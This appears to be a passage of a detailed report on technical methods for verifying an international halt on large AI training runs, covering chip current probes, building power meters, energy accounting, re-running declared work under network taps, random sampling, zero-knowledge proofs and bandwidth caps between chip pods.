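| What inspectors need beforehand | Examples of training and of permitted work | Recordings of every declared job |
| What an alarm suggests | The chip is training a model | The chip is doing something undeclared |
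| Alarms in 28 minutes of declared inference | 3 | 0 |
| Alarms in 8.35 hours of idling | 0 | 1 |
| Time in alarm during undeclared non-AI work | None | 99.8% |

The signature check flags anything undeclared, so an operator who ran a weather simulation without listing it would set off an alarm almost at once. The check even raised alarms for a program that ran the steps of training but discarded every update, so that no model changed. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

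A classifier has trouble with permitted work that is missing from its examples. Kimpson tested two classifiers on the new recordings. Both used Gargiulo and Kulp's design and had been fitted to their recordings. One caught all three hidden runs but also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the hidden runs. The two sets of recordings differed somewhat in equipment and processing, which may partly explain these errors. Still, an inspector could not have predicted which mistake each classifier would make.

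With a signature check, inspectors don't have to anticipate how training will be disguised. Training is also harder to hide, because it has to look like one particular declared job, whereas a classifier might pass anything that doesn't look like training. In Kimpson's experiment, though, the scores for declared and undeclared work overlapped slightly. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on the scale of unusualness, while hidden training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

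This method requires a long list of recordings. Kimpson declared three activities of one small model, but a commercial data centre may run hundreds of models and change them every few weeks. Nobody has measured how many recordings such a centre would need, or how often inspectors would have to renew them.

### Who makes the recordings

A signature check depends on the quality of its recordings, which Kimpson tested by deliberately spoiling them. When the recordings covered only answer writing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. This made the monitor useless, but inspectors would have noticed the problem immediately.

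Kimpson made a subtler and more dangerous mistake by leaving idling out of the recordings that defined normal work but including it in those that set the alarm threshold. Idling then scored as so unusual that the threshold ended up above the scores for hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on the declared work, so inspectors would have seen the same result as at a data centre with no hidden training.

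They could catch this fault by running some training themselves and checking that the alarm sounds. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of such a test, while a working one flagged all of it. This precaution doesn't always work, because if the operator trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the program will classify training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, a small amount of training in the recordings was enough to make the monitor miss the best-hidden run, although it still flagged more than 99% of openly run training.

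Inspectors therefore have to control the recording sessions by choosing the jobs, making sure nothing else is running and coming back on several days. A reference that Kimpson built from a few minutes of recordings from a single day flagged 29% of honest inference recorded on other days.

To make a clean reference recording, inspectors must already know what the chip is doing, which is what they need the recording to find out. Kimpson avoided this problem by making the recordings honestly, so the experiment shows that the check can work with a good reference, but not how to get one from a hostile operator. Nuclear inspectors who compared each weapon with a reference warhead would face a similar problem, because they would first have to establish that the reference was real.

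### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Kimpson got one alarm in 8.8 hours while watching a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour (100,000 ÷ 8.8), or about three every second.

The true figure could be much higher or lower. The only alarm came while the chip was idle. The alarm rate during inference matters most, because a busy data centre spends much of its time on inference, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Kimpson's monitor was tested on less than half an hour of declared inference. It raised no alarms in that time, but the real rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip at the 95% confidence level, or 630,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips.

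Classifiers have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are secretly used for training and the rest are doing permitted work. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 990 chips at any moment and wrongly flag about 3,000, so about three out of four flagged chips would be doing permitted work.

Inspectors can do much better by pooling the alarms, since a large training run occupies many chips at once. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment. If the alarms were independent, that number would practically never reach 100. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would push the number of chips in alarm above 1,000. Inspectors could ignore single alarms and investigate only when at least 100 chips were in alarm at once.

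A threshold of 100 chips would miss smaller runs. On the assumptions used earlier, 100 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit in about twelve days. Pooling each chip's alarms over time would help detect these smaller runs, because a chip doing other work would set off two or three brief alarms a day, while a chip used for training would set off the alarm for much of the day.

Pooling assumes that false alarms on different chips are independent, which may be wrong. Chips in one building often run the same software, share a cooling system and serve the same surge of users, so one change could affect thousands of them together. Kimpson's check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next, which was also the day whose recordings were used to set the threshold. If 100,000 idle chips shifted together in this way, about 9,000 would be flagged at once, and pooling would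 make a harmless change look like an enormous training run. Nobody has measured how strongly false alarms on neighbouring chips are correlated.

### One meter for the whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would also require buying, installing and guarding 100,000 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect the regular rise and fall in power use from a large training run.

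The researchers used simulated power data because companies keep measurements from real AI data centres to themselves. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements. They devised the inference part from descriptions of how chatbot servers schedule their work, and they haven't checked it against real recordings.

The rhythm of training varies slightly because each step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network gets congested. A simple test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of the runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% of those whose rhythm drifted slightly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without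 a training run.

The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with 10,000 chips has no distinctive power signature from outside. If the simulation is realistic, that conclusion holds for slow readings of the overall load but not for a fast meter at the building's own supply.

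Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of disguise, and most barely affected the result. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. But over the 288 periods in a day, a building with no hidden training would be flagged about three times by chance, while one where training was detected in 27% of periods would be flagged about 78 times.

Some runs were much harder to find than that average suggests. The day's readings exposed 87% of the best-hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Most of the others would have escaped the test however long the meter ran. In a small real training experiment, hiding a run this way took 93% more computing to reach the same result. An operator who did this would still probably be caught within a day.

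Training isn't the only source of the regular beat that the meter detects. The chips' own power controls can produce one, and so can large batches of inference or a bank of servers that only process prompts. Training that the halt permits would also produce one. Some data centres may install batteries to protect the electricity grid from sudden swings in demand, and these could smooth the beat away. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

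A single meter can also miss small training runs. The simulated honest building contained eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, each using a little over 1% of the peak power, and the researchers set the alarm so that these jobs rarely triggered it. In a building with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run on 1,000 of them could look like one of these jobs, and it could reach the MIRI draft's limit for new models in twelve days. A single meter is therefore best suited to runs that take up much of the building, and inspectors would need meters on individual rows or racks to find smaller ones.

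### How much computing a meter can rule out

Inspectors might hope to avoid pattern-matching by comparing the total energy the chips used with the energy the declared work required. Any excess would mean the chips had done something else. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work this comparison could rule out.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, they measured costs from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. The cost depends mainly on the number format and partly on the values being multiplied. Even if inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used a standard 16-bit format, each operation could cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The energy the chip uses for everything besides arithmetic is also uncertain. Together these give a limit:

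Hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in the other energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose the operator declares 42% of that, or 131 trillion:

1. The cost of each declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, which adds up to about 143 joules every second.
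2. The other energy is uncertain by about 41 joules a second, which makes 184 joules in all.
3. The cheapest hidden operation costs about 0.51 picojoules, so 184 joules could pay for about 360 trillion of them.

That is 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, which is possible because the chip performs some simpler operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This is a worst case in which every uncertainty favours the cheat, and perhaps no real program could achieve it. Kimpson and colleagues also ran matched jobs on a real chip and hid work equal to 41% of its capacity without using more energy than an honest job. The most that an operator could hide on an A100 is therefore between 41% and 116% of its capacity.

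Inspectors can lower the upper limit if they know more. Each row below adds to the ones above it.

| What inspectors know | Most hidden work they can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work costs at least as much energy as the realistic AI work in the experiment | 0.071 |
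| That the chip was in use throughout, with its data loaded | 0.059 |

For every row but the first, inspectors must also know the chip's clock speed, which changes how much energy every operation uses. No one has a method ready to check the clock speed. If inspectors can't check it, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about one.

Even the lowest figure is a lot of computing in a large building. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for many chips together, but if the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, it would equal the full output of 5,900 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions, that many chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit for new models in about two days. Total energy use is therefore much less useful to inspectors than the pattern of the current.

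### What nobody has tested

The experiments are small compared with the data centres that a halt would cover.

| Experiment | Most chips in one test | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 8 | 70 billion parameters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 | 21 billion parameters |
| Kimpson | 1 | 168 million parameters |
| Kimpson and colleagues, on whole buildings | Simulation only | 30 million parameters, to measure the cost of hiding |

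Nobody has published a test on a cluster of thousands of chips or on a model of frontier size. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, because their chips have to exchange so much data and stay synchronised. Rahman and Tajdari expect this, and their results with eight chips support it. But a large data centre also runs many jobs side by side, and they did not test the ordinary work of serving many users at once.

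All the measured chips came from NVIDIA. A halt would also have to cover Google's and Huawei's chips, and American inspectors in China would presumably find many Huawei chips.

The opponents in these tests were also mild. Rahman and Tajdari did let the designers of some disguises study an earlier classifier, and detection fell to 43% in the worst case. But Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the signature check or include the type that had caused the most trouble for the earlier classifiers. A government that wanted to hide a training run could hire specialists, buy the same probes and practise for months on its own chips before the inspectors arrived.

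None of the three experiments on real chips lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect than other training because much of it is inference, and the occasional updates might be the only sign of training that detectors can pick up.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the whole-building study with real training on many chips and an external meter. In October they did not yet have the equipment.

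## Checking declared work by running it again

A current probe may reveal that a chip is training a model, but not which model, on what data or for how long. The operator knows all of this, so inspectors could ask, if they had a way to catch a lie. Several research groups have proposed one. The operator declares all of its work and keeps the records. The verifier picks a few jobs at random, and a trusted machine runs them again. If the declaration was honest, the second run should give the same result.

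### From declaration to verdict

In a working draft from 2026, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, follows a single chatbot request through such a system:

1. The request enters the data centre over a fibre-optic cable, and the chips send back an answer.
2. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, turns everything that passes into hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that acts as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the traffic would change the hash completely, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text.
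3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic, with a list of what each part of it was.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching traffic to a sealed computing room inside the data centre.
5. Machines in the room confirm that the traffic matches the hashes. They then run the declared model on the same request and compare the answers.
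6. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the check succeeded.

The operator has to commit to the whole record before learning which parts the verifier will test. An operator who can't produce traffic that matches a hash fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the second run produces a different result, the declaration may be false or a component may have malfunctioned, so an inquiry begins.

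Suppose an operator secretly trains a forbidden model on chips declared as chatbot servers. To keep answering customers, the operator uses a much smaller model that needs only a fraction of the chips, and the hashes record that model's answers. When the verifier runs the declared model on the same questions, its answers don't match the hashes.

Declared training needs a different procedure, because repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original. The operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, and the trusted machine repeats only a few of the intervals. It loads one saved copy, trains it on the declared data and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. With 100 intervals, repeating five would take 5% of the original computing.

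### How the proposals developed

Shavit (2023) worked out an early version of this scheme for training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a large language model from 2022. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip's work and record a hash of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would collect these hashes from a random selection of chips. For each hash, the operator would have to supply a training transcript (the data, the settings and the saved copies of the model) that led to exactly the hashed parameters.

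Shavit assumed that governments would keep a reliable register of chips and that chipmakers would add secure logging, but many chips already sold lacked the necessary features. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. An operator could then submit for checking only the chips that had done nothing prohibited. Shavit gave no date for a working system and presented the design as a list of problems for others to solve.

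In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered re-running samples of the declared work on hardware both sides trust, alongside taking measurements from outside the chips. They warned that a determined cheat might defeat the outside measurements.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. A verifier has to establish that the declared work was what the operator claimed and followed the rules, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

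| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment beside the chips |
| Sensors and re-runs | Re-runs check the declared work, and power meters check that it accounts for all the chips' capacity | Unsolved technical problems |
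| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the others. But the taps and the sensors would both probably need a small trusted cluster to analyse their data, and a flaw in that cluster could undermine two layers at once. Baker and colleagues think governments would need relatively little preparation to start on the layers that rely on people. They expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

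*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposes that engineers install special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and that the governments build a separate data centre. Each side would inspect that building and its machines closely enough to trust them. A government could then bring confidential records there for agreed tests, and its rival would learn only the results.

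Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty must cover even secret military uses. They still concluded that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not with what existed in 2025.

### How many samples are enough

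If a fraction f of the work is forbidden, a single random sample misses it with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ, so

Chance of catching at least one forbidden job = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% of the work forbidden and 300 samples, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Samples checked | If 1% of the work is forbidden | If 0.1% is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
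| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. Three hundred samples work as well for a billion jobs as for a million, just as an opinion poll needs about the same number of people in a large country as in a small one.

Suppose the verifier checks 300 random moments of chip time a day at a site with 100,000 H100s. It would have a 95% chance each day of discovering a secret run on 1,000 of the chips, and the run would need twelve days to reach the MIRI draft's limit for new models. If the operator used only 100 chips, the daily chance would fall to 26%, but the run would take almost four months, so the verifier would be nearly certain to discover it. Even the three-hour run on all 100,000 chips would contain about 37 of that day's samples. The verifier might not examine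 those samples until weeks later, but it would still discover the run.

Shavit similarly concluded that stretching a run over a longer period would barely help the operator. But Shavit's scheme requires someone to examine physical chips, which makes each sample expensive. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would need to make about 7,600 chip inspections a year at an owner of 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. Larger runs are easier to catch because they involve more chips, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 770 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that roughly 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has, could watch for runs of that size across ten million chips worldwide, each chip three times as fast as an H100.

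All these figures assume that the samples are independent. If the verifier checks 100 moments on each of three chips, it makes 300 checks, but a chip that does forbidden work probably does it all day. The verifier has then in effect taken only three samples, and the chance of catching a 1% violation falls from 95% to 3%. The figures also don't hold if the operator can predict the samples and keep forbidden work out of them. The agreement has to count missing records as failures, because otherwise the operator could blame a disk failure whenever a sample would reveal a violation.

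The formula also assumes that a check always recognises forbidden work. If each check has only a random 50% chance of recognising it, 300 samples give a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation. If the operator can fool the check every time, taking more samples won't help.

Shavit considered several such tricks. An operator might claim that a trained model's parameters were the random numbers that training began with, or declare one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random numbers that the verifier can regenerate. The operator could also commit to the data and settings before training, before anyone knows what the chips will record. Committing to data in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. Researchers had already fooled earlier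 methods for checking training transcripts, and Shavit expected that a method with proven security might be a long way off.

Under a halt, most of the work in large clusters would be inference, and re-running a few hundred answers takes little compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one H100 at half its peak speed could do the arithmetic for 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each in less than half a minute. In practice it would take longer, because inference leaves much of a chip idle.

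Chatbot text also takes little storage. At 500 billion tokens a day, the service in the earlier example produces about two terabytes of text daily, which fits on one large disk. Training records are much larger. At two bytes per parameter, each saved copy of DeepSeek-V3 is 1.3 terabytes, and an honest record of training would include many copies and some additional data. Shavit expected the costs to grow in proportion to the operator's computing and thought companies would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than 20%. Cankaya suggests a ceiling of 10%, and preferably less than 1%.

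### Why an honest re-run can fail

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

An AI chip rounds its results as it adds numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. That order varies with the hardware, the software and how many users' requests the chip is handling together. Even a tiny difference can change which word the model picks, after which the rest of the answer may differ too. A verifier who treated every mismatch as cheating would often accuse honest operators.

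The simplest remedy is to tolerate small differences, but this gets harder over longer re-runs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputed parts of training runs on other devices and found that the errors were small but grew with the length of the part. For inference, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers than with a common 16-bit format. Another method, DiFR, tests statistically whether an answer plausibly came from the declared model. It can also detect whether the operator secretly used a compressed version of the model to free up chips.

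Any tolerance for differences between the original run and the re-run leaves an operator some room to cheat. The operator could smuggle information past the network taps by encoding it in the choice among acceptable answers. Cankaya therefore wants re-runs to match to the last bit.

Cankaya's supporting study, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), reports that inference on NVIDIA chips can be reproduced bit for bit without slowing the chips down. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact parameters, the software versions, how the model was divided among the chips and how many requests they processed at once. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The software must also avoid operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A different type of machine can then repeat the additions in the original order. Cankaya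 demonstrated this on a small model with 4 billion parameters, using a program not yet built for speed.

Operators could also switch to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. In November, *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reported identical outputs on different kinds of hardware, including with a frontier model. Switching would make re-runs much simpler, but operators would have to convert their models and change the software that serves them.

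Even exact methods will produce some false alarms, because components fail and cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in memory. If one in a thousand re-runs of honest work failed, a verifier who checked 300 a day would get a false alarm about every three days. At one in a million, it would be about one every nine years. Cankaya worries that governments will get used to dismissing mismatches as glitches, which could let cheating go unnoticed, or that they will treat each glitch as a violation and the agreement will collapse. Cankaya proposes that both sides measure the ordinary failure rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

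### Work that never entered the record

A verifier who samples the declared work will never pick a job the operator left out. The network taps are supposed to close this gap by recording all traffic in and out, declared or not. A secret training run usually needs data from outside and ends with a model that somebody wants to use elsewhere. If the operator can't explain some of the traffic, the verifier has grounds to investigate.

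*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device for this purpose, which would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre. It would also remove hidden signals, such as messages a cheat might encode in the timing of data packets.

Taps at the edge of a site are cheap because comparatively little data passes there. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that their initial cost is under 0.01% of the data centre's. Chips exchange far more data inside the site during training, so the verifier would probably have to record random samples of that traffic.

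For inference, Cankaya would instead divide the building into groups of a few hundred chips and put taps around each group. A group can run a chatbot by itself, but training a large model across several groups would send a large amount of data through the taps.

A group that small could still break the rules. Three hundred H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days, using data already in storage or text that another model had generated inside the group. The operator would then have trouble getting the trained model out. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Cankaya thinks inspectors could keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line, below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out the model would take 35 years. But the same channel could carry about 30 tokens of text a second,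 so the operator could smuggle out the model's answers instead.

The verifier could make a secret run harder by filling all the memory in a group with random data, then asking for random pieces of that data to confirm that nothing else is there. This would erase any half-trained model. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the chips' working memory and hours for the disks.

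A similar test could check what a machine is holding in memory during normal work. The verifier would ask for a random piece of the declared model and time the reply. Local memory responds in about 100 billionths of a second, while fetching the data from another server takes at least ten times as long. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can reliably tell a local reply from a remote one.

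Re-running the declared work also makes the energy comparison more precise, but not precise enough to rule out a good deal of hidden work. Taps are more promising if operators can explain nearly all their traffic. But much of the traffic in a real data centre, such as software updates, file transfers and maintenance, is unrelated to users' queries, and Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question.

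### Keeping models and data secret

The records contain a company's most valuable secrets and its customers' conversations. No American company would hand these to a Chinese inspector, and a Chinese company would be just as reluctant to hand its own to an American one. Hashes solve this problem while the records are in storage, but a re-run requires some machine to process the real data.

Shavit proposed a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world, and Harack and colleagues' mutually verified data centre serves the same purpose. Both depend on machines that rival governments can trust. Cankaya doubts that governments will ever trust each other's advanced chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical make-up of a few regions, without adding any circuits, and the change would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear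 arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

In Cankaya's design, the operator, the verifier and a third party each supply their own machines. The machines stand in the same sealed room, receive the same data and run the same job. Nothing leaves the room unless all three results agree. A saboteur would have to compromise several different machines in the same way at the same time.

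The operator needs to know that the verifier's machine isn't secretly sending data back to the verifier. Each outgoing cable passes through a splitter so that both sides can see everything that leaves. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope because it contains no electronics. The fast chips that do the calculations don't have to be trustworthy. They receive the question but not the operator's answer, so a compromised chip can't simply copy it.

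The verifier's machine could still leak a little information by deliberately giving a wrong result, since the resulting disagreement would pass one bit to the outside. Cankaya would limit how often such disagreements may happen before someone investigates. The limit has to be strict because the machines in the room handle model parameters and customer data, where even a few bits might matter.

### Proof without a second run

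Cryptography might make the sealed room unnecessary. Lawfare describes the general technique, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result but can be certain that it is genuine. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could show that a declared model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters.

Such proofs take a lot of computing because the operator has to turn every multiplication in the model into a mathematical statement about whole numbers and then prove all the statements together. ZKML, an early system, took about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, to prove one calculation by a model with 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM (2024), took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb for inference, the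 pass itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an A100 at half its peak speed would finish in a third of a second. The proof therefore took around 2,400 times as long as the pass itself.

Proving every answer would take too much computing, but a company could prove a sample. In Cankaya's example, an operator has 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. By setting aside 100 of them for proofs, it could check about 11,000 requests a day. If none failed, that would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the day's declared requests were false. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computing for a model a hundred times larger, but nobody has tested zkLLM's method at that size.

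The proofs have other limits. zkLLM's proofs cover a version of the model converted to whole numbers, whose answers can differ slightly from the ones users received. The verifier would have to tolerate those differences or ask for a proof that also reproduces the original rounding, which nobody has yet built. The verifier also learns the model's design, including how many layers it has, which a company may want to hide. A proof about a declared request doesn't help find undeclared ones, so the taps and guards would have to stay.

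### From drawings to hardware

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In August, *TIME*'s *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on such tools.

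The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system for re-running work. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and opened them to attack by a government-funded team. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures. This should be a harder test than the ones designers set for their own systems.

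The gateway device is further behind. Its designers estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months with comparatively few materials. Equipment that could withstand a hostile government would take much more work. For that, Cankaya wants to use components that suppliers already make, so that governments could install a finished system within weeks or months of signing an agreement. The draft doesn't estimate how long the design and testing would take, and it includes a request for security experts to point out mistakes.

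American and Chinese engineers would also have to trust the same design. Shih and colleagues call for research on verification that both countries can trust. The machines in the sealed room protect each side only if that side's engineers understand the system well enough to build their share of it.

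## Limits built into chips and networks

Sampling, sensors and re-runs can reveal a forbidden training run, but they don't stop it, and a three-hour run could finish before anyone looks. Engineers have proposed changing the chips, or the cables between them, so that large training runs become very slow or impossible while chatbots keep working. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into or attached to a chip that report on, limit or switch off its use.

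### Why training needs faster connections

To train a large model quickly, a developer usually gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. In each step, every group calculates how it would change each parameter, and the groups must average these changes before the next step or their copies will drift apart. During inference, groups that serve different users have nothing to average, so only text needs to go in and out of each group.

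Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated the difference for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. They assumed "pods" of 128 H100s, with fast connections inside each pod:

1. Each change to a parameter takes up two bytes, so a pod sends about 810 gigabytes per training step and receives as much back.
2. A step took 6.2 seconds, which makes 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
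3. For inference, 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second, so 128 chips could read about 40,000.
4. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary, so the prompts need only 85 kilobytes per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic between pods as inference does. But a developer who wanted to evade a cap could train with much less traffic. In one experiment, pods trained a small model for 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. In another, researchers compressed the changes to a model by a factor of 117 while fine-tuning it. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could combine a hundredfold saving from each method.

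| Traffic for one pod, in one direction | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with both savings | 13 megabytes |
| Suggested cap | 125 kilobytes |
| Reading prompts | 85 kilobytes |
| Writing answers | 17 kilobytes |

Under the cap, even the economical version of the training run would take about 100 times as long. Each exchange would last 18 hours instead of about ten minutes.

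The cap would also make loading a model onto the chips very slow. Llama 3.1 would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and inspectors could watch the switch without seeing any code or data. A cheat could use these full-speed periods to merge the work of several pods, but each pod would first have trained alone for about 28,000 steps, far more than the 500 in the experiment. Inspectors could also require that any data entering a pod during these periods match the hash of a declared model.

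The developer could instead put different layers of one model on different pods. The pods would then exchange the intermediate results for each token, which are much smaller than a full set of parameter changes but still much larger than text. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the cap would limit such a run to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the results were compressed a hundredfold, whereas Llama's actual training processed 2.6 million per second.

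### Large models and small ones in 2026

The calculation uses a model from 2024, and companies now often serve a large model from many linked chips. A cap allows this if the whole model fits inside one pod. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Llama 3.1 needs at least eleven of them, and a model with five trillion parameters would need 125 just to hold the parameters. If an operator split a model like Llama between two pods, each token would require sending about 33 kilobytes from one to the other, and the cap would allow fewer than four tokens per second.

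Inspectors could make the pods bigger. Under a halt they would know the size of the largest permitted model, because nobody could legally train a larger one. But a bigger pod can do more training by itself, and the cap doesn't limit training inside a pod. On the assumptions used earlier, 128 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit in nine days and its limit for new models in three months. With 512, those times would fall to about two days and 23 days.

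Newer models also handle more text per chip. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, about an eleventh as many as Llama. If the same pod could read eleven times as many tokens, the prompts would need some 930 kilobytes per second, more than seven times the cap. The operator could probably stay under the cap by compressing the text, since 17 bits per token is more than it needs. If negotiators instead raised the cap in proportion, the new cap would slow the economical training run about tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Images and video need much more data than text, so pods that produce them might require a higher cap and closer supervision.

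Small models are a more serious problem. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one of these projects exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A full update for a model that size is about 20 gigabytes, which would pass through the suggested cap in 27 minutes if compressed a hundredfold. A developer might therefore train a 10-billion-parameter model across many capped pods, and could exceed the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by training it on about 17 trillion tokens. The compression result comes from fine-tuning, so it may not hold for a whole pre-training run. Still, the cap is much better at preventing a frontier-sized run than at enforcing the MIRI limit.

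Reinforcement learning can also get around much of the restriction. Most of the pods could generate answers and send the best ones as text to a single pod for training. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cap might not slow training much if most of the computing went into generating data. The developer would still have to send the improved parameters back to the other pods. If it could do so only every 48 hours, those pods would often use an outdated model, and a hash check at each opening could block the update altogether. Without that check, reinforcement learning could continue, though somewhat less efficiently.

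### Chips that connect only to approved partners

Scher and Thiergart would put the cap in the network equipment. This makes it easy to install, but a government that left the agreement could remove it just as easily by restoring the fast cables. Building the restriction into the chips would make it harder to remove.

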